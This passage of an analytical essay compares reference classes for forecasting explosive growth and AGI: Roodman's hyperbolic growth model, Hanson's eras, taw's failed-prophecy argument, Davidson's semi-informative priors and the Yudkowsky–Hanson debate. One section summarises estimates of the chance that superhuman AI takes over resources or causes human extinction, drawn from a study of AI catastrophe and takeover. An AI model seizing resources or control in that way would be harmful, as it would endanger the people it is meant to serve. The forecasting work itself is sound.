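In Roodman's preferred version, the chance that the economy never reaches infinity is about 1 in 10⁶⁹. That number assumes that the equation is true and will stay true, so it is almost useless for estimating the real chance of an explosion. Roodman doesn't believe output will become infinite, because inventions take time to spread and the Earth receives a limited amount of energy. When he simulates an economy in which growth depletes natural resources, output shoots up and then collapses to zero. He concludes that the economy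 is less stable than it looks and could explode or implode.

His own tests also show where the equation fits badly. When he fits it only to data before 1820, actual output in 1820 falls at the 95th percentile of its predictions. When he repeats the test for 1870 and 1913, output is again above the 90th percentile, while the four most recent observations, all since 1990, are low. If random shocks explained these errors, the high and low results would be scattered across time rather than grouped by period. The nineteenth century therefore looks like a break with the past, as in Hanson's model, and recent growth has been slower and steadier than the equation predicts.

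Roodman's estimates imply that world product would grow about 7% a year at its 2019 level, but in his data it had grown by 3.5% a year since 2010. If the same curve started from 3.5% growth, it would reach infinity around 2071 instead of 2047.

On the model's median path, output rises by 54% between 2019 and 2025, but it rose by only about 19%, partly because of the pandemic. Under the model, a shortfall of that size would happen by chance about one time in five, so these six years can't refute the curve, though they do continue a run of slower growth than the model predicts that began around 1960.

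### A date that moves

The predicted date of infinity tends to move later as new data arrive. When Roodman stops his series in 2000, the median date is 2031, and adding the next 19 years of data postpones it by 16 years. In population studies, *Hominid evolution* (2010) refitted von Foerster's type of curve and got about 2040 instead of 2026. If growth stays constant, the date will keep moving later with each update.

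Forecasts from much older data do better. AI Impacts extrapolated growth from earlier periods to calculate when it would have reached infinity. Growth between AD 1 and 500 gives a date between 1700 and 2000, and growth between 500 and 1000 gives about 2100. A medieval forecaster with these figures would have expected an extraordinary economic change at roughly the time when industry transformed the economy. The same test on Hanson's class put the start of industry around AD 3230. The comparison somewhat favors the hyperbola, because AI Impacts estimated B from all of history, including the industrial era. Growth from 1300 to 1950 wrongly gives a date in the late twentieth century.

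In his post *Hyperbolic growth*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argues for acceleration by listing how long world product took to double. By his estimate, the first doubling after AD 1 took 1,000 years, and the next ones took 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years. On average, each took 55% as long as the one before. The 15-year doubling ended in 1975. The next took 20 years, and the one after that was taking even longer when he wrote.

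Christiano still thought that acceleration would probably return. He argued that about half of history, measured in doublings instead of years, belongs to the rapid acceleration around the farming and industrial revolutions, so slow and fast periods are both common. He sketched a sequence in which a 20-year doubling ends in 2025 and the next ones take 10, 5, 2, 1 and half a year, though he said it might equally begin in 2045 or 2075. World product did double between about 2004 and 2025, but steady growth would have produced that doubling too, so the first test is whether the next one takes 10 years. With Roodman's B of 0.55, the next doubling would take nearly 14 years, and world product would reach infinity around 2068 instead of 2043.

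### One curve or several eras

The hyperbola that best fits Hanson's data has an average error of 10%, while both of his own models err by less than 2%. The hyperbola also reaches infinity in 2004, four years after he revised his paper.

Hanson's models have eight adjustable parameters, while the hyperbola above has three (a, B and T), and more parameters always improve a fit. Five extra parameters would not normally cut the error by a factor of five or more with 54 data points, so they alone can't explain the gap. But Hanson's 54 figures aren't all separate measurements, because researchers interpolated many of the ancient ones.

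The comparison also disadvantages the hyperbola because it treats history as a fixed curve plus errors. If one disaster sets the economy back, the curve counts as wrong at every later date until the economy catches up. In Roodman's version, a disaster shifts the whole future path, so it counts against the model only once. Most of the observed history falls between the 40th and 60th percentiles of his simulations.

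Roodman tested his curve against constant exponential growth and easily rejected the latter, but hardly anyone believes that growth has been constant since 10,000 BC. The serious rival to his curve is a series of eras, and nobody has yet compared the two using the same statistical method. The existing evidence is mixed, since the clustering in Roodman's tests favours eras but the medieval forecasts fit the curve better.

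The practical difference between the curve and Hanson's eras is also smaller than it seems. Roodman has pointed out that the eras lead to something like a singularity as well, because each is shorter and grows faster than the last. The warning signs would differ, though. If growth follows the curve, it should rise well in advance, with world output doubling in 10 years before it doubles in 5. A new era could instead begin in a small part of the economy and hardly affect world growth until shortly before it takes over.

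### The quality of the ancient figures

Ben Garfinkel doubts that the data can support any long-run curve. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), he examined the evidence for growth before 1500 and called most of it extremely unreliable. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all come from a single speculative paragraph in an older book.

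The book was an atlas of population history by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Coefficient Giving quotes them as saying, "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Estimates from other sources rarely differ from theirs by more than 30%, but this agreement is weak evidence, because demographers have copied and adjusted one another's estimates for decades. In a database that climate researchers use, the uncertainty in population estimates is 75% either way for AD 1 and 100% for 10,000 BC.

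An error of that size could easily create or hide an acceleration. Roodman's series gives a world population of 4 million in 10,000 BC, 168 million in AD 1 and 438 million in 1500.

| Population in AD 1 | Doubling time, 10,000 BC to AD 1 | Doubling time, AD 1 to 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| 168 million | 1,850 years | 1,090 years |
| 252 million | 1,670 years | 1,880 years |

If the true figure for AD 1 was half as high again, growth did not speed up at all between the two periods.

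Figures for earlier times are worse. Hanson used an estimate of half a million people around 750,000 BC. Roodman found that the original paper had multiplied a density of 0.28 people per square kilometre by an inhabited area of 34.5 million square kilometres, but the product is 9.65 million. Kenneth Weiss, the paper's author, readily accepted that there was probably a mistake when Roodman wrote to him. The corrected figure is more than twice the usual estimate for 10,000 BC, which would mean that population shrank between those dates, while Hanson's model has output growing steadily.

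Garfinkel thinks the evidence fits a one-time change around the Industrial Revolution at least as well as it fits a long acceleration. In his regression on population before 1700, the exponent could lie anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.5. That range includes zero, which would mean exponential growth, but its upper end is close to Roodman's 0.55. So pre-industrial data can't determine which account is right.

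Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mainly argued against a B of exactly 1, as in Kremer's theory, even though any positive B leads to a singularity. He also said that claims about which model fits better mean little unless the person making them specifies how the random errors behave. But he accepted that growth may well have come in episodes, and that those episodes may all be in the past.

To test the effect of bad data, Roodman raised or lowered all his figures by their estimated uncertainty, and the median date moved only from 2047 to 2043 or 2050. But he moved every figure in the same direction, which leaves the order of fast and slow periods almost unchanged. The test doesn't cover the error in the table above, where one figure is wrong and its neighbours are right.

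In the discussion under Garfinkel's essay, Christiano accepted that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are too poor to use. He argued that the remaining evidence still favours acceleration, since growth clearly sped up after 1500, when the data are better. Garfinkel answered that a one-time change would produce the same rise, and that luck contributed to it, because potatoes and maize from the Americas fed more people in Europe and Asia. By the end, Garfinkel considered the two readings about equally plausible, and Christiano said he concluded from history only that rapid acceleration might or might not come soon.

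Garfinkel's objection weakens the argument for a curve more than it strengthens any rival. Hanson's eras and the belief that growth was slow and steady before industrialization both rely on the same population figures.

### Falling birth rates and machine workers

Kremer's theory requires more output to lead to more people, and so to more ideas. Even if the curve describes the past, this no longer happens, because richer societies now have fewer children. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, uses this change to explain why growth accelerated for 10,000 years while income per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for the last 150. He then examines whether AI could restore the link between output and ideas and push growth above 30% a year by 2100. If machines can do people's work, an economy can use extra output to build more machines,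 which can produce both goods and ideas.

Roodman's equations let us check the argument. New ideas seem to be getting harder to find. Suppose each 1% improvement in technology reduces by x% the amount of new technology that a given research budget buys. In Roodman's example economy, where labour, capital, skills and technology all respond to output, steady growth is unstable as long as x is below 9. He adapts a well-known study of American research and gets an x of about 3, so growth would still accelerate.

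That result depends on population rising with output. If population instead grows independently of output, the same condition lowers the threshold from 9 to about 1.6. An x of 3 then exceeds the threshold, and growth can settle at a steady rate. Machine workers would make labour grow with output again and raise the threshold back to about 9. The exact numbers depend on Roodman's illustrative values, but they show how falling birth rates could have ended the acceleration and how AI could restart it.

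The historical growth curve is therefore a suitable reference class only for economies in which the number of workers rises with output. It can't be used to predict when machines will be able to replace workers, so it doesn't by itself support a date like 2047. A forecaster who expects such machines in 2035 or 2100 should date the acceleration from that year.

Economists disagree about how much human work AI must replace for growth to accelerate. Korinek thinks automating AI research could be enough, while Charles Jones expects the remaining human tasks to hold growth back for decades.

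Suppose machines take over tasks that fill 90% of working time, and everyone moves to the remaining 10%. If those tasks are still needed in the same proportion, output can rise tenfold, but growth then has to stop because everyone is already working on them. At 30% a year, a tenfold rise takes about nine years. Tasks that only people can do may therefore limit how long a growth explosion lasts more than they limit its speed, unless firms are slow to adopt the machines. If machines never take over more than half the work, output can only double, which would be hard to distinguish from a few decades of ordinary growth.

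### Additive growth

A recent finding challenges even the assumption that technology grows exponentially. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds that total factor productivity, the part of output that economists can't attribute to the amount of labour and capital, grows by a constant amount rather than by a constant percentage, as standard theory assumes. (This is Callum Jones of the Federal Reserve Board, not Charles Jones.)

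If American productivity in 1947 is set at 1, it has risen by about 0.025 every year since. That was 2.5% growth at first, 1.25% after 40 years, when productivity had doubled, and 1% after 60 years. Because the yearly increase stayed the same while productivity rose, the percentage growth rate fell, which is the slowdown that has puzzled economists since the 1970s.

When fitted to the years 1947 to 1983, the additive model came close to predicting 1984 to 2019, whereas the exponential model's predictions were much too high. Across 23 countries, the exponential model's ten-year forecasts had errors 30% to 60% larger than the additive model's, and the additive model did better in most countries. Even a forecaster who strongly favoured the exponential model in 1890 would have become nearly certain of the additive model by 2022.

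In the accelerating equation, B is −1 when the yearly increase is constant and must be above zero for hyperbolic growth. The two estimates measure different things, since world product also grows when population and capital grow, and Roodman's data cover 12,000 years instead of 130. But Kremer and Roodman both rely on technology to keep growth accelerating. If better technology doesn't help people find the next improvement any faster, as the additive model suggests, all the acceleration would have to come from more inventors or more machines.

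Jones and colleagues also find that the yearly increase in American productivity began to rise around 1930, and by 1950 was more than three times as large as before. Neither of their models could have predicted the change, and both models' forecasts for the 1950s were far too low. The additive trend had held for the forty years before 1929, but extrapolating it from then would have given badly wrong forecasts for the next forty. Productivity that rises steadily for generations and then shifts to a faster pace looks more like Hanson's eras than like a smooth curve, although this shift was tiny compared with the ones he describes.

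## Failed prophecies and past research goals as the reference class

Kurzweil, Hanson and Roodman build their reference classes from things that happened, such as computers getting cheaper and economies growing. A sceptic can instead treat the Singularity as a prediction and ask how often predictions of that kind come true. *Reference class of the unclassreferenceable*, a post by taw on the rationality forum LessWrong, does this and concludes that the Singularity is very unlikely.

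### taw's argument

taw puts the Singularity in a class with every other belief in the coming of a new world, good or evil. The class is huge, and by taw's count not one of the beliefs has come true. Beliefs in almost all-powerful beings, which would include a superhuman AI, have the same record. Predictions that depend on technology nobody is close to having do only slightly better.

Many of the predictions in this class are religious. In the 1840s, tens of thousands of Americans followed the preacher William Miller in expecting Christ to return, with 22 October 1844 as the final date. Others look more like Kurzweil's forecast. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how the historian Henry Adams derived a "Law of Acceleration" in 1904 from the rate at which coal production doubled. He later extended it to human thought and predicted that progress would become "a straight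 line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. That date has passed, as have Good's of 2000 and Yudkowsky's of 2021.

The argument requires no data on computers or growth, and it guards against the real danger of trusting the case for a new world because it feels convincing, as Miller's followers did. taw invited readers who disagreed either to find a convincing class in which the Singularity is likely or to say in which situations the outside view fails and how to recognise them.

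### The replies

Yudkowsky summed up taw's rule as "On average, nothing ever happens for the first time". Before 1903 it would have ruled out the Wright brothers' aeroplane, because every earlier attempt at powered flight had failed. Another commenter, michaelsullivan, pointed out that the rule would reject any new technology before it worked, since earlier attempts at it either don't exist or all failed.

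The rule gives the right answer about perpetual motion machines, as the commenter CronoDAS replied. But people could tell flying machines and perpetual motion machines apart in advance, because birds showed that heavy things can fly and physics gave independent reasons to reject perpetual motion. Both are facts about how the machines would work, which taw's reference class leaves out.

A commenter called Roko asked why reference classes work at all, and answered that cases which look alike on the surface usually share hidden causes that determine their outcomes. taw's class groups people by what they expected, regardless of why they expected it. Miller relied on the Book of Daniel, Adams on coal and Good on machines that design machines, so Miller's failure is hardly evidence about Good's prediction.

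Small changes to the class can also reverse the answer. If the class is "enormous changes in society", as the commenter Jonii suggested, many of its members did happen. Yudkowsky put taw's own scepticism in the class of beliefs that the future will be just like the past, which have also always failed, and called the exchange "Reference Class Tennis". This reply goes too far, because someone who doubts the Singularity can still expect plenty of change. taw did, but thought it would come gradually, as past changes had. Carl Shulman answered that a Singularity need only be sudden compared with earlier changes, and referred taw to Hanson's forecast.

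The force of taw's argument depends on what "Singularity" means. One commenter noted that if it means a point where present theories of society stop working, it belongs with claims that current models will fail, which nearly always come true. If it means a quantity reaching infinity in finite time, nearly all the other members of its reference class are theories that turned out to be wrong.

The class also leaves out any new world that nobody prophesied. As far as anyone knows, no hunter-gatherer predicted farming, and hardly anyone before 1750 foresaw industrial growth, so the two largest breaks in economic history don't appear in it. taw's record measures how well prophets do. The past rate of jumps in growth, about 7% per doubling of world product, is better evidence of how often the world changes. But taw does show that a confident belief in a new world is almost no evidence that one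 is coming, so the case for a Singularity has to rest on the mechanism.

### From no successes to almost no chance

Even if taw's class is the right one, a success rate of zero so far doesn't mean that the next case has no chance. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for such records. He assumed that every case has the same unknown chance of success, p, and that before any evidence all values of p between 0 and 1 are equally likely. After n failures and no success, each value of p has a weight proportional to (1 − p)ⁿ, and the average of p with those weights is

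1/(n + 2).

A hundred failures therefore leave a chance of 1/102, or about 1%. The result depends heavily on how one counts the record (the figures are invented):

| Record | Chance for the next case |
|---|---|
| 100 separate failures | 1/102 = 1.0% |
| The same 100, treated as 10 traditions that each failed once | 1/12 = 8.3% |
| 100 failures and 3 successes that people had forgotten | 4/105 = 3.8% |
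| 1,000 failures, of which people remember 100 | 1/1,002 = 0.1% |

The second row matters because prophets copy one another. taw accepted that such cases are almost never independent and that exact numbers are hard to get. Selective memory also biases the count in both directions. Once a prediction comes true, it soon looks like common sense and people stop counting it as a prophecy, while the failures of thousands of obscure prophets went unrecorded.

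Laplace's starting assumption is also too generous here, since it gives the first prophecy ever made a 50% chance. Someone who started with a chance of one in a thousand would be at about one in 1,100 after a hundred failures. A long record of failure justifies a low number for the next prophecy, but whether that number is 8% or 0.1% depends on choices that the record doesn't determine.

### The record of AI predictions

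Predictions of human-level AI are a narrower reference class. Armstrong and colleagues studied a database of 257 predictions about AI made from 1950 to 2012, of which 95 gave a date. The dates showed no sign of converging. Excluding dates after 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years among experts and 27 among non-experts. Predictions that had already failed looked much like those still open. Over a third of the dated predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the time of writing.

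These failures are far from independent. If twenty people in 1970 predicted AI by 2000, all twenty were wrong for the same reason, that AI hadn't arrived by then. Treating 95 predictions as separate trials in Laplace's rule would count the same fact many times. Someone who always says "in twenty years" will eventually be right if AI ever comes. The record is therefore weak evidence that AI won't arrive, though it is a good reason to ignore the dates people give.

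A popular explanation for the dates is that forecasters want to be alive for the event. In 1993 Pattie Maes of MIT listed colleagues who had predicted that people would copy their minds into computers, and found that each predicted date fell around the predictor's seventieth birthday. Kevin Kelly of *Wired* later turned this into the Maes–Garreau law, which holds that people predict a hoped-for technology will arrive at about the latest date when they could still benefit from it. Armstrong and colleagues found no evidence of this pattern in their much larger set. Many of the predicted dates fell well before or well after the end of the predictor's expected life. Wishful thinking may still affect forecasts in other ways, but there is little evidence for this pattern beyond Maes's list.

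Credentials didn't help forecasters much either. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which founded the field of AI, suggested that ten men could make a "significant advance" in a summer on problems such as getting machines to use language and improve themselves. The group that wrote it included the designer of IBM's first mass-produced computer and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. Armstrong and colleagues think the group's confidence was reasonable at the time, since its members had a long record of solving problems that seemed similar. In effect, the group took an outside view with its own past work as the reference class.

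The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had no background in computing, did better in a 1965 paper called *Alchemy and AI*. He too took an outside view, but his reference class was AI research itself, where early successes had been followed by grand claims, unexpected difficulties and then disappointment. He correctly predicted that the optimism of 1965 would fade. But he also claimed that computers could not deal with the ambiguity of ordinary language, which language models now handle routinely, so even a pattern of disappointment that lasts for decades does not show that the goal is out of reach.

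Fisher and Severini help explain why experts and non-experts did equally badly. They argue that disputes over whether AI will transform society depend less on technical facts than on views about how technology develops over history, which AI researchers have no special training in. In their view, anyone who calls the transformation inevitable bears a heavy burden of proof.

Fisher and Severini also note that belief in transformative AI creates competitive pressure to build it first. Most beliefs in taw's class had no such effect. Believers in AI can try to bring it about by paying for chips and researchers, which Miller's followers had no way to do for the Second Coming. Money doesn't guarantee success, but it makes the religious failures a weaker guide.

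### AI as one ambitious research goal among many

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, compares AI with other research goals instead of other prophecies. He forecasts artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has heard only how many people were working on AI, how much computation they used, and that they hadn't succeeded yet, and he asks how that person should forecast AGI.

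After 64 years of failure, Laplace's rule gives a 16/81, or 20%, chance of AGI in the 16 years from 2021 to 2036. But it would have given a 50% chance in the first year of research and a 91% chance within the first ten years. The result also depends on the unit of time, because the ten-year chance rises to 99% if each month counts as a trial. When a reader defended the rule in a comment on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, Davidson conceded that the optimism at Dartmouth was some reason for a high starting chance, but not one as high as 50%.

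He therefore sets the chance of success in the first year from four reference classes:

| Class | First-year chance | How informative Davidson finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technology that a scientific field is trying to build | About 1/300 (1/50 if optimistic) | Most |
| Technology that transforms work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| Transformative technologies that fields were pursuing in 2020 | Below 1/100 | Weakly |
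| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

For the top row he lists 11 major achievements, which took a median of 75 years. He then lowers the estimate because the list leaves out failures. Mathematical conjectures have the best data but resemble AGI least. He calls all four arguments fairly weak, settles on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, and picks 1/300.

From there the calculation is short. If the first-year chance is 1/N, then after n failures the chance for the next year is 1/(N + n). With N = 300 and n = 64, that is 1/364. The chance of failing in all 16 years to 2036 is

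363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379 = 95.8%,

because everything between the first numerator and the last denominator cancels. The chance of success is therefore 4.2%, the figure Davidson gives. For m further trials the general formula is m/(N − 1 + n + m), where N − 1 is the number of trials that gives an even chance of success from the start.

Davidson also counts trials by effort instead of years. A trial can be a 1% increase in all the research ever done on AI, or a 1% increase in the computation used to train the largest AI system. To convert, he assumes that research effort in a typical field grows by 4.3% a year, and that one doubling of research is worth about five doublings of computation. AI research grew faster than that, by about 11% a year, so more trials fit into each year. The formula then gives:

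| A trial is | Trials for an even chance | Failed by 2020 | Due by 2036 | Chance by 2036 | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 299 | 64 | 16 | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| 1% more research | 1,265 | 671 | 168 | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| 1% more computation, largest run costs $100 million | 6,325 | 4,087 | 772 | 6.9% | 7.0% |
| 1% more computation, largest run costs $100 billion | 6,325 | 4,087 | 1,467 | 12.3% | 13% |

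Other ways of counting computation, including some that start the count much later than 1956, raise his central figure for the computation-based estimate to 15%. He gives 30% weight each to years, research and computation, and the last 10% to AGI being impossible. Applying these weights to 4%, 8% and 15% gives about 8%. His full calculation, which also reduces the weight of any version that made AGI likely before 2020, gives 7.5%. He considers anything from 1% to 18% plausible.

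The failures so far lower the forecast less than a sceptic might expect. If the chance in the first year is 1/1,000, 64 years of failure only lower the yearly chance to 1/1,064. The forecast for 2036 is then 1.5%, which is small almost entirely because the starting figure was so low. Counting from 5000 BC, on the view that people have tried to automate their work since then, would lower the 4.2% forecast to 0.2% if every year counted equally. But ancient years saw far less progress than modern ones. When Davidson weights each year by its economic growth, the seven thousand years before 1956 amount to only 220 trials, and the forecast is 2.7%.

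If a forecaster allows for the possibility that AGI can't be built, a lower initial chance of success can lead to a higher forecast later. Suppose a forecaster in 1956 gave that possibility 20% and used Laplace's rule for the rest. The rule makes early success so likely that AGI's absence by 2020 would have raised the probability of impossibility above 90%, leaving a chance of between 1% and 2% for AGI by 2036. With a first-year chance of 1/100 instead, the probability of impossibility rises only to 29%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 6.3%.

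A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a visual guide to the model, called the method "useless" because research has no clear first trial whose chance of success anyone could sensibly estimate. Davidson agrees that a constant yearly chance is unrealistic. He tested a version in which researchers must complete ten steps in order, keeping the chance of success within a century the same. It gave a much lower chance in the early years, but after about 50 years the two versions differed by less than a factor of two, so the choice between them matters fairly little by now. The objection about the first trial is harder to answer, because raising its chance of success from 1/1,000 to 1/100 multiplies the forecast by six.

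### What AI progress since 2020 adds

No AI system meets Davidson's definition yet. In METR's tests of November 2026, models still fell short of people at some kinds of judgement. If no system meets the definition by the end of the year, the calendar version will have 70 failures and ten years left, which gives a probability of 10/379, or 2.6%. Davidson calculated in advance that his full forecast for 2036 would fall from 8% to 4.6% if there was no AGI by 2025.

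The estimate from the computation version also falls, although companies increased computation much faster than in his cautious scenario, where it grows about 2,000-fold between 2020 and 2036. Outside estimates put the largest training runs of 2025 at roughly a thousand times the computation of GPT-3, the largest in 2020. A thousandfold increase counts as 694 failed trials. If computation continued to grow to the level in his $100 billion scenario, the chance by 2036 would now be 6.5% instead of 12.3%.

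Over the past six years, AI has gone from writing plausible paragraphs with GPT-3 to completing, with Claude Opus 4.6, about half of the programming tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours. Davidson's model counts this progress as one more failure to build AGI, which is a perverse way to read it. He left such evidence out on purpose and meant his figure as a starting point for people to adjust.

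The adjustment can be large. Davidson's 4.6% chance of AGI by 2036 means odds of about 1 to 21. If progress like that of 2020–2026 is ten times as likely in a world where AGI arrives by 2036 as in one where it doesn't, the odds become 10 to 21, or a chance of about one in three. If it is only twice as likely, the chance is 9%. Nobody has measured this ratio, and estimating it requires a judgment about how close present systems are to AGI, which the outside view was supposed to avoid. Davidson's classes are still useful as a check on that judgment. Starting from his 4.6%, recent progress would have to be about 21 times as likely in the first world as in the second before AGI by 2036 became more likely than not.

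### Classes for an AI catastrophe

Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, applies the same approach to what might happen once superhuman AI exists. He collects reference classes for which we can observe, or at least bound, how often disaster follows. The table gives his averages for the risk of human extinction over fifty years.

| Class | Ordinary average | Geometric average |
|---|---|---|
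| Species wiped out by a newly intelligent species | 6.69% | 0.524% |
| Past inventions that seemed threatening | 3.94% | 2.78% |
| Products with a serious defect | 2.29% | 0.0645% |
| AI systems so far | 0.0718% | 0.139% |
| Known extinction risks, such as asteroids | 0.00539% | 0.000365% |

The ordinary average in the top row is more than 1,200 times the one in the bottom row. Switching between ordinary and geometric averages also changes the figures, by a factor of 13 for intelligent species. For AI systems the geometric average is higher than the ordinary one, which is impossible with the same figures and weights, so the two must differ in some input. The figures for inventions also depend on a starting assumption like Laplace's, because no invention has yet caused human extinction.

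Depending on how he combines the classes, his estimated chance of extinction from AGI by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. His estimate of the share of humanity's present resources that AGI would control ranges from 5% to 60%. The second range is higher partly because it draws on classes that involve no extinction. For example, governments and companies control 20% of resources on his ordinary average, and he also extrapolates how much of the economy AI could automate.

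Freitas-Groff finds the complaint about reference class tennis "informative but not all that damning". Some classes are more plausible than others, and comparing them shows which one a forecaster must rely on to reach a given number. A high estimate of the probability of human extinction depends mainly on what humans did to other animals, so a forecaster defending one has to argue that AI would relate to humans as humans related to mammoths.

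## The origin of life and of human intelligence as the reference class

Yudkowsky would rather not use a reference class for AI, but in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, a 2010 forum post, he says that if he had to choose one, it would be enormous changes in what does the designing. He counts two so far: the start of life, after which natural selection could build complicated things, and the shift from evolution to human design. An AI that redesigns itself would be the third, and he thinks anyone who expects things to go on roughly as before will "end up looking pathetically overconservative".

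### Two changes of designer

Before life, nothing on Earth could keep an improvement and build on it. Once molecules began to copy themselves with occasional errors, the better copiers became more common, and over billions of years this process produced eyes and wings. Evolution is slow because each change has to arise by chance and then spread over many generations. Human engineers can reject a bad design without building it, and they can borrow ideas from anywhere. Yudkowsky gives the example of an engineer who sees bees building hives and beavers building dams, and designs a dam with a honeycomb structure. People reached the Moon 66 years after the first powered aeroplane flight, and natural selection hardly changes a large animal in that time.

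Farming changed how people got their food, but the designers before and after it had the same kind of brain, so Yudkowsky's class implies a bigger break than farming. It can't give a date for that break, because two events about four billion years apart provide only one interval. It also can't give a rate, because nothing did any designing before life began, which leaves no earlier speed to compare with evolution's.

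Even the claim about size depends on how size is measured. Hanson's class also includes the arrival of humans, which in his preferred model sped up growth less than farming did. The comparison is weak because it compares the growth of animal brains with the growth of the human population. Still, a fundamental change can take a long time to affect output. People made stone tools for more than two million years before anyone farmed.

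The class also includes only changes that turned out to be enormous, so it can't show how likely a new change is to be enormous. A fairer class would include every change in how designing works, such as sexual reproduction, which lets evolution combine useful mutations from two parents, or writing, which lets engineers learn from people who have died. Some of these changes took a very long time to matter. Sexual reproduction, for example, began over a billion years ago, hundreds of millions of years before the first animals.

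Yudkowsky himself puts little weight on the class and offers it mainly to show how little such comparisons settle. A comparison will look obvious only once the outcome is known. If one AI rapidly outgrows everything else, people will say it was like the origin of life. If the whole economy speeds up, as Hanson expects, they will say it was like the start of farming, and if nothing happens, as taw expects, they will say it was like a failed prophecy.

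### Draws from one barrel

Yudkowsky's main objection concerns the evidence for the outside view. In the experiments on planning, a student has many past assignments, which resemble the next one as closely as they resemble each other, and roughly the same causes operate each time. He compares this to "many draws from the same barrel". A student who says that this time will be different is probably wrong, because students said the same about earlier assignments.

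Farming and self-improving AI are not samples from the same population, so an experiment showing that students finish their homework late is not evidence that extrapolating from farming works better than thinking about how AI works. Yudkowsky finds Hanson's extrapolation interesting but doesn't accept it. He rejects the further claim that forecasters should stop there and distrust any argument about the details of the case.

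Yudkowsky's test is hard to apply to Hanson's class, because Hanson's cases hardly resemble one another either. If growth sped up by similar factors after such different events, a similar speedup after another kind of event is more plausible than Yudkowsky suggests. But Hanson has only three such factors, so the similarity could be luck.

A commenter objected that the evidence for outside views goes beyond homework. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that simple statistical models generally beat experts at forecasting political events, and that experts with one big theory did especially badly. Yudkowsky, who hadn't read Tetlock's book, replied that such experts have poor incentives and that he would be suspicious of any model that researchers had built with hindsight. Tetlock's results support the outside view in messier cases than homework. But they only weakly support using it on a Singularity,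 because the events he studied, such as changes of government, have a record of similar events.

People who agree on the cases may still disagree on the forecast, as another exchange under the post shows. Hanson thought the obvious outside view of meeting aliens was the record of past contacts between peoples. Yudkowsky asked why one shouldn't instead extrapolate a trend from those contacts, with more advanced technology bringing more peaceful contact, and predict extremely peaceful aliens. The same history supports opposite forecasts, depending on whether one uses its average or its trend. Yudkowsky suspected that people look for whichever version supports what they already believe.

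### The Phillips curve and unchanged brains

His other objection is the Lucas critique, which comes from economics. In 1958 the economist William Phillips showed that British wages had risen faster when unemployment was low, in data going back to 1861. The United States followed the same pattern between 1961 and 1969, when unemployment fell from 6.7% to 3.5% and inflation rose from 1% to 5.5%. Some economists concluded that a government could accept a little more inflation in return for more jobs. But by 1975 the United States had 8.5% unemployment and 9.1% inflation.

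The curve had depended on people expecting stable prices. When prices rose faster than workers had expected, their labour became cheaper in real terms and firms hired more of them. Once workers came to expect inflation, they asked for raises to match it, and the extra jobs disappeared while the inflation remained. In 1976 Robert Lucas drew the general lesson that a policy can change the pattern it relies on.

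Yudkowsky applies this to economic growth. People have reinvested the gains from farming, science and computers in more food, more people and better tools, but they have never been able to reinvest them in bigger brains, faster neurons or better low-level neural algorithms. Every growth rate in recorded history therefore comes from a period when one important input, the brain, stayed fixed. An AI that can improve its own mind would not have that limit.

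The critique is a reason to distrust the old growth rate, but it doesn't supply a new one. Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps warned in the late 1960s that the Phillips curve would break down, and they could say how because they had a specific theory of expectations. Yudkowsky claims much less. He uses what he calls the weak inside view, reasoning from causes to a direction of change without giving a date or a number. For example, he argues against Kurzweil that faster engineers should speed up Moore's Law.

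A forecast without a date is hard to prove wrong, since its author can always say the event hasn't happened yet. Yudkowsky also goes further than his method allows when he predicts, in the 2010 post, that an AI will improve itself inside one project rather than as part of a general economic acceleration. Faster thinking makes faster progress likely, but it doesn't by itself imply that one project will get far ahead of all the others.

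### Hanson's defence

Hanson replied in the comments that the post misrepresented him. He said he had spent more time than most people on Yudkowsky's arguments, and that the projection from past growth was only one of his replies. He also argued that inside and outside views differ in degree. Both use abstractions, which are terms that group cases together and omit their details. Outside views use terms close to what anyone can observe, such as population or output, while inside views use terms that are harder to observe and longer chains of inference. He wrote that "the key issue is how well grounded are those abstractions".

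Hanson had made the underlying argument in his long debate with Yudkowsky in 2008. He argued that new abstractions are easy to invent and that most turn out to be useless, so people should test them on familiar problems, where mistakes soon show up, before applying them to remote ones like the far future. Economists have used terms such as "growth rate" and "return on investment" on thousands of ordinary cases. Yudkowsky's forecast depends on "intelligence" and "self-improvement", and Hanson asked him to say what those terms leave out, why leaving it out is reasonable, and how well other people have done when they used them.

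Yudkowsky accepted that Hanson didn't usually end the conversation, but maintained that one of Hanson's 2008 posts had done so by warning readers to expect "excuses" for why the next jump would be an exception. Hanson explained that he meant to discourage people from relying too much on inside views, not from exploring them. Yudkowsky replied that this was hardly better, since it let people discuss his arguments but not take them seriously. He was right, because a warning that people often make excuses doesn't show that a particular reason is bad.

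Hanson made the stronger argument about untested terms. Yudkowsky said he had no problem with Hanson's proposal to compare abstractions by their track records, but he didn't produce a track record for his own. He proposed instead to list the bare facts without labels and see how much they imply about AI. He thought this would make the inference from farming to self-improving AI look weak, and it does, but the inference from the origin of life looks weak too.

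Hanson's argument also has a gap. He thinks two things are worth comparing if they share one useful abstraction, and growth in output is a well-tested one. But economists tested it in economies run by people, so those tests don't answer the Lucas critique, which concerns what happens when something other than people does the work.

### Fermi's reactor

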